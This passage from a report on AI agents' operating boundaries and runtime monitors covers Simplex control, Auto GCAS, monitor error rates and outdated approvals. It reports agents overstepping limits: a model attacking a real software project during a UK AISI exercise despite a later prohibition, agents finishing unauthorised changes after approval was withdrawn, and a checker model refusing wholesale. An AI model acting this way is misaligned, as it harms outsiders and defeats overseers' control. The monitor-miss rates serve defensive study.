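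Under this rule, every added condition reduces the time the agent can act alone. If a boundary has ten conditions and the system can read each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it can read all ten only about 90% of the time, and the agent cannot act alone for the other 10%. Attackers can also block the agent from acting alone by disabling the change calendar just before they strike. Leaving the agent some milder measures helps during such periods. In Kang and colleagues' second scenario, a clock drifts after maintenance, legitimate logins fail in large numbers, and an agent revokes the credentials of an entire organisation. They propose stopping autonomous revocation whenever a maintenance or clock warning is active, and using steps such as limiting login attempts or asking users for further proof of identity instead.

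The boundary also needs an owner who keeps track of its versions. Otherwise, nobody can establish after an incident which limits applied when the agent acted. Kang and colleagues assign this work to the organisation that deploys the agent, since its staff know when they migrate files. *Toward a Science of Intent* shows that a revision permits no new actions if it only makes existing conditions stricter. In an emergency, the owner can therefore tighten a boundary within minutes, without a full review. A revision that adds a tool or a role can permit new actions, so it needs a fresh judgement of fitness.

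Finally, the company has to specify what the system does when it leaves the boundary. Kang and colleagues define four control states: the agent only proposes actions, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions that someone has authorised in advance, or halts. Leaving the boundary should put the system in a named state. The company must also decide what happens to actions already under way. Suppose the firewall agent starts a one-hour block at 1:50 and maintenance begins at 2:00. The block could end at once, run until it expires or wait for an analyst's decision. Any of these might be reasonable, but if nobody chooses, the software will still do one of them.

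### Permissions and forbidden actions

Companies already use access permissions to control what software can do. The firewall agent's account, for example, has permission to block addresses, and that permission is the same at any time of day and during a migration. A boundary specifies the circumstances in which the agent may use the permission without asking. An agent still needs an account that can isolate production servers, even if it may isolate them only after two people approve.

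A list of forbidden actions leaves anything not on it possible, including actions nobody thought of, whereas a boundary excludes anything not within it. Kang and colleagues require both, which is sensible because their context condition can temporarily widen the boundary. A severe alarm might justify isolating one production server, but the list can still prevent the agent from revoking every credential in an organisation, however severe the alarm.

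### Construction zones and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo responded that the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

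The incidents are consistent with either of two failures. If Waymo's domain excluded active closures, the cars failed to recognise that they had reached its boundary, and the remedy is better detection. If the domain included closures, the cars could not handle conditions the company had cleared them for, and the remedy is better driving or a narrower domain.

The ban deals with both by replacing a condition that is hard to observe with an easier one. A construction closure can appear overnight, and officers holding back traffic have no fixed location, but a map shows which roads are freeways. The new boundary is much cruder, because it also rules out every freeway trip without roadworks. A good safety record on those trips doesn't help Waymo, because the department objected to repeated failures in one condition.

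MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo therefore cannot demonstrate a repair by sending empty driverless cars onto those freeways. The restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Although the order covers only California, Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Stopping in all of them is a sound response to a boundary failure, since a car that misreads a closure near San Francisco may well misread one in Phoenix. Waymo's freeway rides in California had already stopped once in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned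 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, so ending the first pause had not resolved the problem.

### Telling a model its limits and enforcing them

A company can write a boundary into an AI agent's instructions, or build it into the network and tools so that the agent cannot cross it. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the difference matters.

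In July 2026 UK AISI gave agents a security exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left their internet access open. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had expected the agents to keep away from outsiders but had not told them to, because the instruction had not seemed necessary. The institute also had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran.

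Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation to find out what would have stopped the model. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. This did not lower the attack rate, although the model increasingly recognised, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. They then added an explicit written prohibition, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

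So information about the target made no difference, while the prohibition usually worked. With only 25 replays, the true failure rate under the prohibition could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. The prohibition appeared in a summary of the model's earlier work, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often come in the operator's instructions, which might have more effect. The model's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were also off. But even a 3% failure rate would be far too high, because each failure is an attack on a stranger.

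An enforced boundary does not depend on the model's judgement. If the network carries traffic only to the machines in the exercise, a model that mistakes an outsider for a simulated character still cannot reach them. UK AISI likewise concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring, that it made before resuming most of its work.

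A machine cannot enforce every limit. A network filter can block a destination, but it cannot detect a misleading message to somebody at a permitted address. "Do not deceive anyone" therefore has to remain an instruction, and it is only as reliable as the model is at following instructions. A company should still give the model the full boundary, since the prohibition prevented most of the attacks in the replays. It should then enforce a cruder version around the most serious harms, even if this blocks some useful actions.

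### Can anyone draw a boundary around an open-ended task?

Operating conditions are easier to define for driving than for a general assistant, because engineers can list road types, speeds and weather, whereas the assistant may receive almost any request in almost any setting. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that ODDs have not spread beyond driving to AI systems in general. It argues that without an ODD, the number of possible uses makes the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate. It proposes a new set of categories for AI, starting with the field of application, but a company would still have to work out which values to write under each category.

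The usual approach is to make the domain smaller. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific function, but not those of a general-purpose system. They also discuss *micro-ODDs*, which divide a broad domain into small ones. For an office assistant, this would mean a separate grant for rebooking domestic flights in the same cabin, instead of a broad grant to "handle travel". The company can list what could go wrong with a rebooking: the wrong traveller, a late arrival, an excessive fare. However, with smaller domains, the system crosses between them more often and has to detect reliably which one it is in.

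Under denial by default, the company lists only the circumstances in which the agent may act alone, and everything else goes to a person. The company therefore doesn't have to foresee everything that might happen. If the list contains only domestic flights, a request to rebook through a country that requires a visa goes to a person even if nobody thought of visas. However, the agent will sometimes ask about trivial matters. *Toward a Science of Intent* treats this as a failure too, and notes that a system that escalates every case is "safe but unusable".

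Denial by default blocks an action when a listed condition has an unfamiliar value, but not when the relevant condition is missing from the list. For example, a boundary that permits action only in "approved low-change windows" excludes a migration even if nobody mentioned migrations, but the same migration would pass every check if the boundary had no time dimension. This part of the objection stands. A company can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, by looking for missing dimensions after each false alarm and by granting autonomy first where an overlooked condition would do little damage.

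Some work loses its purpose if it is divided into small domains. UK AISI wanted to learn which routes an agent would find, so it could not list the permitted routes beforehand, but it could still limit which computers the agent could reach. For tasks like this, the workable boundary limits what the agent can affect and leaves it free to choose its steps within that limit.

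## Runtime monitors: what can be checked and stopped in time

A boundary protects people only if something detects that the system is about to cross it and stops the action in time. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have worked on this problem for decades. Their best-known solution, the *Simplex architecture*, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that people can trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider family of methods, called *runtime assurance*, that filter a controller's commands before they reach the machine.

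### Acting while recovery is still possible

A Simplex system has an *advanced controller* that does the job well but is too complex to verify, such as a neural network. Its *backup controller* is simpler and only keeps the machine safe. A monitor observes the machine and the proposed commands, and a *switching rule* determines which controller is in charge. The system repeats the same steps many times during operation:

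1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because a machine can be undamaged and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car with speed *v*, maximum braking *a* and distance *d* to the wall can still recover if

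v² / 2a ≤ d

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the threshold for braking has to be 35 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding such a margin as a common technique. The size of the margin depends on how fast the state can change and on the length of the time step. A larger margin is safer but restricts the advanced controller more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this trade-off as the central problem of the design.

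This arrangement is attractive for AI because nobody has to prove the advanced controller safe. A company can install a new model without verifying the monitor and backup controller again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced controller, and they advise against the arrangement if a simple controller could do the job alone. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if a single crash takes down the monitor or the backup controller.

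The firewall agent could work this way. The AI system chooses which addresses to block, and a plain limit on login attempts takes over if its choices go outside the grant. Many office tasks have no such backup. No simple program can rebook a trip, for example, so the only alternative to the AI system is to do nothing, which is safe only if no urgent work is half finished.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

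In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of a Simplex system, with the human pilot in place of the advanced controller.

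The F-16's backup controller has a single manoeuvre: roll to wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a digital terrain map that includes a safety buffer. If the path would hit the buffered terrain, the system takes over, then hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, engineers can verify it in advance. Pilots also recognise it from their training, which helped them trust it.

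The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To define interference, they used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The resulting limit is 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If Auto GCAS takes over later than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system has not interfered.

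This restraint matters because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said a single false "fly-up" (a recovery with no collision ahead) would probably make them do so. Programmers seem to react similarly to interruptions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the recovery works when it starts, but establishing the 98% figure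 would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot flies without its protection at those times. Acting after a subsystem failure could be dangerous because, with faulty navigation data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If an AI's permission to act alone relies on a monitor, the monitor's absence should be a reason for the AI to stop acting alone.

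### Shielding a learned policy

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) from rewards for good results. Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but this does not guarantee that the policy will avoid them in use. *Shielding*, which Ghanem's factory design also uses, blocks or replaces an unsafe action before it reaches the machine. Designers can also use a shield during training, so that the system does not break the machine while trying out actions.

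Some shields switch to a backup controller, as Simplex does. Others make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe:

u_act = the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

Here u_des is the command the policy outputs and u_act is the command the machine receives. If the policy outputs a speed of 20 metres per second where anything above 15 is unsafe, the shield sends 15 instead. The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outside researchers can program over the internet, uses this kind of shield. Its operators cannot verify every program submitted, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

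Replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one works well for speeds and steering angles, but less well for office software. If the policy selects a payment of €6,000 and the limit is €5,000, the nearest permitted payment is €5,000, which underpays the supplier and makes the accounts wrong. Blocking the payment or asking a person is better.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however well somebody builds it. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave a precise account of which security policies a mechanism can enforce by observing a program as it runs. If the monitor's only power is to halt the program, it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation always happens at a definite point. Formally, a rule *P*, understood as the set of acceptable runs, is a safety property if every run σ satisfies

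σ ∉ P ⇒ some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in P

Once the rule is broken, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Basin et al. (2012), summarizing the result, add that the monitor must be able to judge compliance from the sequence of actions alone.

Errico's rule that an agent may not send external email after reading personal data is a safety property, because a monitor can halt the agent before the email goes out. The requirement that every complaint eventually gets an answer is not a safety property. Even after a month of silence the answer could still come, so a monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the agent would not enforce the requirement either, because it would prevent the agent from answering.

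Adding a deadline helps only partly. The rule "Answer every complaint within 48 hours" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot prevent the violation. It must also be able to do something else, such as call an employee after 40 hours or send a prepared reply.

Checking other rules requires comparing several runs. A company may want two customers with the same history to receive the same offer, but one conversation doesn't show what the other customer would have received. And a monitor cannot enforce even a safety property, such as a ban on misleading emails, if it cannot recognise a violation.

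### Which rules belong at runtime

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes practical tests for deciding where a rule belongs. A rule is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement if the system can observe the event beforehand, the rule is determinate, the intervention is tolerable, and later review would be too late. One of Koch's examples is a purchasing agent that needs human approval to spend more than €5,000. The table compares a €5,000 payment limit with an instruction to treat customers fairly.

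| Test | Payments above €5,000 need approval | "Treat customers fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event observable beforehand? | Yes, the order contains the amount | Rarely, because unfairness often appears only across many customers |
| Is the rule determinate? | Yes, it compares two numbers | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| Is the intervention tolerable? | Usually, because most payments can wait | Doubtful, because it would hold up ordinary conversations on uncertain grounds |
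| Would later review be too late? | Often, because the money may be gone | Sometimes, but an audit can find a pattern and the company can compensate people |

The payment limit passes, but the monitor should add up related payments so that an agent can't send €3,000 twice to the same supplier without approval. The fairness rule fails as a runtime rule but is still a valid requirement. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) calls such rules "misplaced". For the similar requirement that supplier rankings remain fair, Koch recommends careful design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

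A company can still extract from a vague rule a part that can be checked, such as "never charge more than the published fee". That part is worth enforcing, but an agent that never overcharges may give some customers worse service. Koch warns that such a translation can replace a broad requirement with a misleading substitute. His tests are for reviewing designs, and he has not tried them on deployed agents.

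### Faster than the harm

A rule can pass all these tests on paper and still fail because the monitor is too slow. Start a clock when an unsafe action begins. The monitor needs some time to detect it, more time to decide what to do, and the intervention needs time to work. If the harm becomes unavoidable after T_harm, prevention requires

T_detect + T_decide + T_intervene < T_harm

All the times on the left should be worst cases. A monitor that usually responds in two seconds but takes a minute under heavy load may fail during an attack, when the load is highest. The last term is easy to forget. Auto GCAS has to act before the final moment because the pull-up takes time, and its 1.5-second rule limits how early it may act.

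By the developer's account, Claude Code deleted about 468 of the live project's files per second. If a monitor had raised an alarm immediately and someone had taken 30 seconds to stop the agent, it would already have deleted about 14,000 files. A faster human response would not have solved this. For an irreversible payment, T_harm is practically zero, so the check has to finish before the money leaves, and the customer has to wait for it.

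A company can also limit how fast an agent can do harm. If the agent may delete at most ten files a second, it can delete at most 300 in the same 30 seconds. The limit slows large legitimate deletions, but it gives an imperfect monitor more time to catch harmful ones.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose an AI system takes 100,000 actions a month, 100 of them unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

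| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 8.7%, even though both error rates sound low. The reason is that safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, so a small percentage of them is still a large number. In general, if *p* is the share of unsafe actions, *c* the share of these that the monitor catches and *f* the share of safe actions it wrongly flags,

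share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching 99% of the unsafe actions instead of 95% would add only four real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Each alarm also becomes less likely to be real as the agent improves. If the agent takes only 10 unsafe actions a month, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

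Whether 999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If each one goes to an analyst, analysts will soon stop taking them seriously. In Claude Code, a block normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm means one more attempt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason users can tolerate occasional wrong blocks.

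The five missed actions a month may be tolerable if they are mistaken one-hour blocks, but perhaps not if they are mistaken wire transfers. Hobbs and colleagues similarly contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than opening the doors unnecessarily.

### Fixed rules and learned monitors

Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as a payment limit or a list of permitted addresses. Others use a trained AI model to judge whether the proposed action fits the request. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts structural limits, such as network isolation, with classifiers, which can judge meaning in narrower areas. For example, a fixed rule can block every push of code to a public site, but it cannot determine whether "clean up my branches" includes branches that colleagues use.

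*Parallax* (2026), which proposes a layered security system for agents, tested how often its layers blocked legitimate actions. The fixed rules and simple heuristics blocked none of 50. When the system also applied a learned classifier to every type of action, it blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks, labelling ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as attacks with complete confidence. It was trained on the text of planted instructions, not on the kind of data that agents' actions contain. By default, the system instead sends these types of action to a different model, which checks them in context. With this setting, the system blocked none of the 50, though with so few actions tested, the true rate of blocking legitimate actions could still be as high as about 6%.

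A fixed rule can have a low rate of wrong blocks and still be bad, since a rule that permits everything never blocks legitimate work. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules permit any command that begins with "python", which looks specific but lets the agent run any program it writes. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules while its automatic check is on.

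Fixed rules work best where a precise limit exists. In Claude Code, fixed rules run first and allow harmless operations such as reading files. Only the remaining actions reach the classifier. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier is designed never to approve these, even at the user's request, although users can still run the command themselves.

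### Published error rates

Developers have published unusually detailed figures for learned monitors that approve programming agents' actions. Anthropic's classifier makes a quick decision first, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, adding the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of *overeager* actions that got through, meaning those that went further than the user wanted, rose from 6.6% to 17%. In the example of 100,000 actions, the second stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms and let through about ten more unsafe actions.

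At an error rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 200 tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming errors are independent. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

OpenAI's Codex uses a separate agent to review actions that would leave the *sandbox*, the restricted area where the programming agent normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically happens to 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which rejects 7. The programming agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asks the user after the other three. In tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial examples of overeager actions.

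Outside researchers found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. They recorded every action that reached the checkers and compared the checkers' decisions with a reference answer for each task.

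| Source and test | Unsafe or out-of-scope actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overeager actions and ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not given |
| Anthropic, August 2026: artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial overeager actions, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
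| Trębacz and colleagues: planted instructions to run code or leak data | 0.7% | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

These figures are not a basis for ranking the products, because each test defines a bad action differently. The developers mostly tested actions that look dangerous, such as leaking a password, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any action on a target outside the permitted set, including routine deletions of the wrong person's files. Their samples are also small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. But on their tasks, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

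The main cause was missing information about what the user allowed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the checker approved the deletion of someone else's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, so no checker could have applied it reliably. Anthropic describes a related weakness in its own classifier, which usually detects the danger in the cases it misses but misclassifies the action as one the user has agreed to.

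Stronger models did not consistently help. Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one left the number of misses almost unchanged for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the checker asked for its detailed judgement, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134, so a company that looked only at misses would have mistaken this malfunction for an improvement.

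Stating the permitted scope helped much more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request that named, for example, the owner and project whose files the agent could delete. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The researchers marked the answers against the same restrictions that these sentences stated, so the results apply to a company that states its limits completely.

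Testers also managed to deceive OpenAI's reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. A written scope reduces how often the agent needs to be stopped. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each of the three agents with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

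## Deciding on each action: mandatory gates, risk scores and outdated approvals

An action can be wrong even when a monitor confirms that the system is still inside its boundary. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose AI agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount only a senior employee may approve. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the insurer can no longer rely on it.

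A simple payment limit may miss this if it reads only the order in the payment queue, which may still be for $4,800. A check that reads the current estimate would stop the order. The insurer therefore has to know which facts the approval rested on and whether any have changed.

### Tying an approval to its facts

Bhadane and colleagues separate the *approval*, a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from the *allowance*, the control system's permission to carry the action out. The claim goes through these steps:

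1. The control system checks the proposed payment against the claim file, the current rules, the agent's authority and the required evidence. Everything is in order, so it issues an allowance.
2. It stores everything it read to reach this decision, including the $4,800 estimate and the $5,000 limit. This is the *read set*.
3. The revised estimate enters a log in which nobody can change or delete earlier entries. Because the estimate is in the read set, the control system cancels the allowance.
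4. It decides again on the current facts. A loss of $7,200 needs senior review, so the payment waits and the claim goes to a person.
5. After the review, the control system checks all the requirements again. Immediately before paying, the software that sends the money confirms that the allowance is still current.

Changing the customer's telephone number would not cancel the allowance, because the decision did not depend on that number. But if the estimate rises to $7,200, the allowance is cancelled and stays cancelled even if the estimate returns to $4,800, so the payment needs a new decision.

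The read set is most useful when no simple limit would catch the change. In another of their examples, a senior underwriter (an employee who decides which risks to insure) approves a policy for a commercial property after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth. The order to issue the policy is unchanged and a valid approval is on file, but the underwriter never considered the fourth exception.

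European payment law already ties approvals to part of what the customer agreed to. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code that authenticates an online payment works only once and becomes invalid if the amount or payee differs from what the customer accepted. This prevents someone from altering the payment, but the code remains valid if the reason for paying disappears.

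*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers changes in the surrounding facts. If a company approves an invoice and then blocklists the vendor, the paper's system cancels the approval even though the order is the same. The system can also hold database changes open and compare them with what the company approved. If marking an invoice as paid also triggers an unapproved notification, the system reverses both changes before they become final.

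### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They compared it with a system that decides once and never rechecks its decision.

| Result | Decides once | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that later became invalid and that the system identified (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
| Adverse effects, among 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
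| Proposed actions escalated to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |

The one remaining adverse effect came from an action that was valid when it left the system. The facts changed before the effect was complete, so the system had to compensate for it.

The comparison is weak evidence for the design. The simpler system could not recheck anything, so it was bound to miss all 15 outdated approvals. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and the rules themselves and used no live agent. They acknowledge that a system that applies the current rules at dispatch could detect many of the same changes. Two of the four authors, including Bhadane, give email addresses at RunCtrl, apparently a runtime control company. The replay confirms that the logic works as specified but does not measure how often approvals become outdated in practice.

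It also depends on a complete read set, because an outdated approval would stay in force if a fact missing from the set changed. The researchers specified the relevant facts by hand. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change in the file made 74 new decisions and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version with a read set did neither.

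### Outdated approvals in deployed agents

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives better evidence that the problem is real. It collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have fixed. In five of them, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the product went beyond the approval without any such change, for example by running a command with arguments that the user could not see. Thirteen of the 17 flaws are in OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

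Agents do not reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro told agents to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. When the agents received a notice, those numbers fell to one and zero respectively. Companies should therefore send such notices, but someone can still withdraw an approval after the agent's last check, so the service that makes the change must also check that the approval and its conditions still hold.

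### Checking and acting in one step

Even a check immediately before the action leaves a short gap. Programmers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines the problem in AI agents and describes a classic defence, which is to combine the check and the action in a single operation.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that an earlier check cannot provide a guarantee. Let Adm(s, a) mean that action *a* is admissible in state *s*. In a system that checks and acts separately, the following can happen:

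1. The system checks the action in state *s*, where Adm(s, a) is true, and records "allow".
2. Another process changes the state to *s\**, where Adm(s\*, a) is false.
3. The system acts on the recorded "allow".

Adding another check before step 3 only shortens the gap. An *atomic* system makes the check and the action indivisible, for example by locking the records during both, so nothing can change between them. The proof assumes that some changes can make an approved action inadmissible and that the control system cannot prevent, delay or foresee them, so it does not apply where nothing else can alter the state. If a person approves an escalated action, the system has to check it again when it acts, because the state may have changed since the escalation.

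How much the gap between checking and acting matters depends on its length and on who can exploit it. If 1% of approved claims change each day and the insurer pays three days after approval, about 30 of every 1,000 payments are based on outdated facts. A recheck one second before payment reduces that to about one in 8.6 million. An ordinary recheck may be enough for accidental changes, but not if an attacker can time the change or several agents draw on the same account. Two agents can each see €10,000 in an account and each pay out €6,000, unless the bank checks the balance and takes the money in one step.

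The approval and the money are often in different systems, which a single lock may not cover. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that permits one exact action, works once and soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires, so a ten-second reservation could allow the action up to about ten seconds after the withdrawal. In tests, the process took about 50 milliseconds, on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorisation check. *HGC* (2026) similarly records permission for one attempt, rechecks it just before sending the request and then uses it up.

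Atomicity applies only to facts the system has recorded. If the revised estimate is still in an assessor's inbox, the insurer can check and pay the claim in one atomic step and still use the old estimate.

### Gates and weighted scores

A decision at execution usually rests on several checks, and the company has to choose how to combine them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, a policy that specifies what an AI system may do as the evidence changes. Its mandatory gates cover matters such as whether the information is fresh, whether the component is suitable for the task and whether a qualified reviewer is available when one is needed. Each gate returns 1 (pass), 0 (fail) or "unknown". The rule for acting is

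permit = [the chosen next step is to act] ∧ [every applicable gate = 1]

As with boundary conditions, "unknown" counts as a failure. The system must then do something else, such as try again, ask a person or stop.

The alternative is to add up warning signs and act if the total is low enough:

permit if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ < τ

Here each *m* is a risk signal, each *w* is that signal's weight and τ is the threshold for refusing. Zabolotnii takes the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold of 0.6 from an introductory example in a vendor's documentation. Suppose the insurer applies these weights to three warning signs: the claim exceeds the agent's limit (0.45), a required document is missing (0.30), and the payee's bank details changed today (0.25).

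| Warning signs | Score | Decision by score | Decision by gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| Over the limit | 0.45 | Pay | Hold |
| Document missing, bank details changed | 0.55 | Pay | Hold |
| Over the limit, document missing | 0.75 | Hold | Hold |

In the second row, nothing else looks wrong, so the agent pays a claim it has no authority to pay. Other factors should not outweigh a limit on authority. A score is better suited to weak signals, such as an unusual hour or a new device, that mean little individually but more in combination.

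Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, similarly argues for a *Right-to-Act protocol*, under which an action may run only if it meets every required condition. In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI proposes with high confidence to disable an account after repeated automated flags, but nobody has established whether the user or a compromised device caused the activity. A score threshold could still allow the AI to disable the account, while the protocol would defer the decision, escalate it or request information. Lavi reports no experiments and does not disclose how to choose or implement the conditions.

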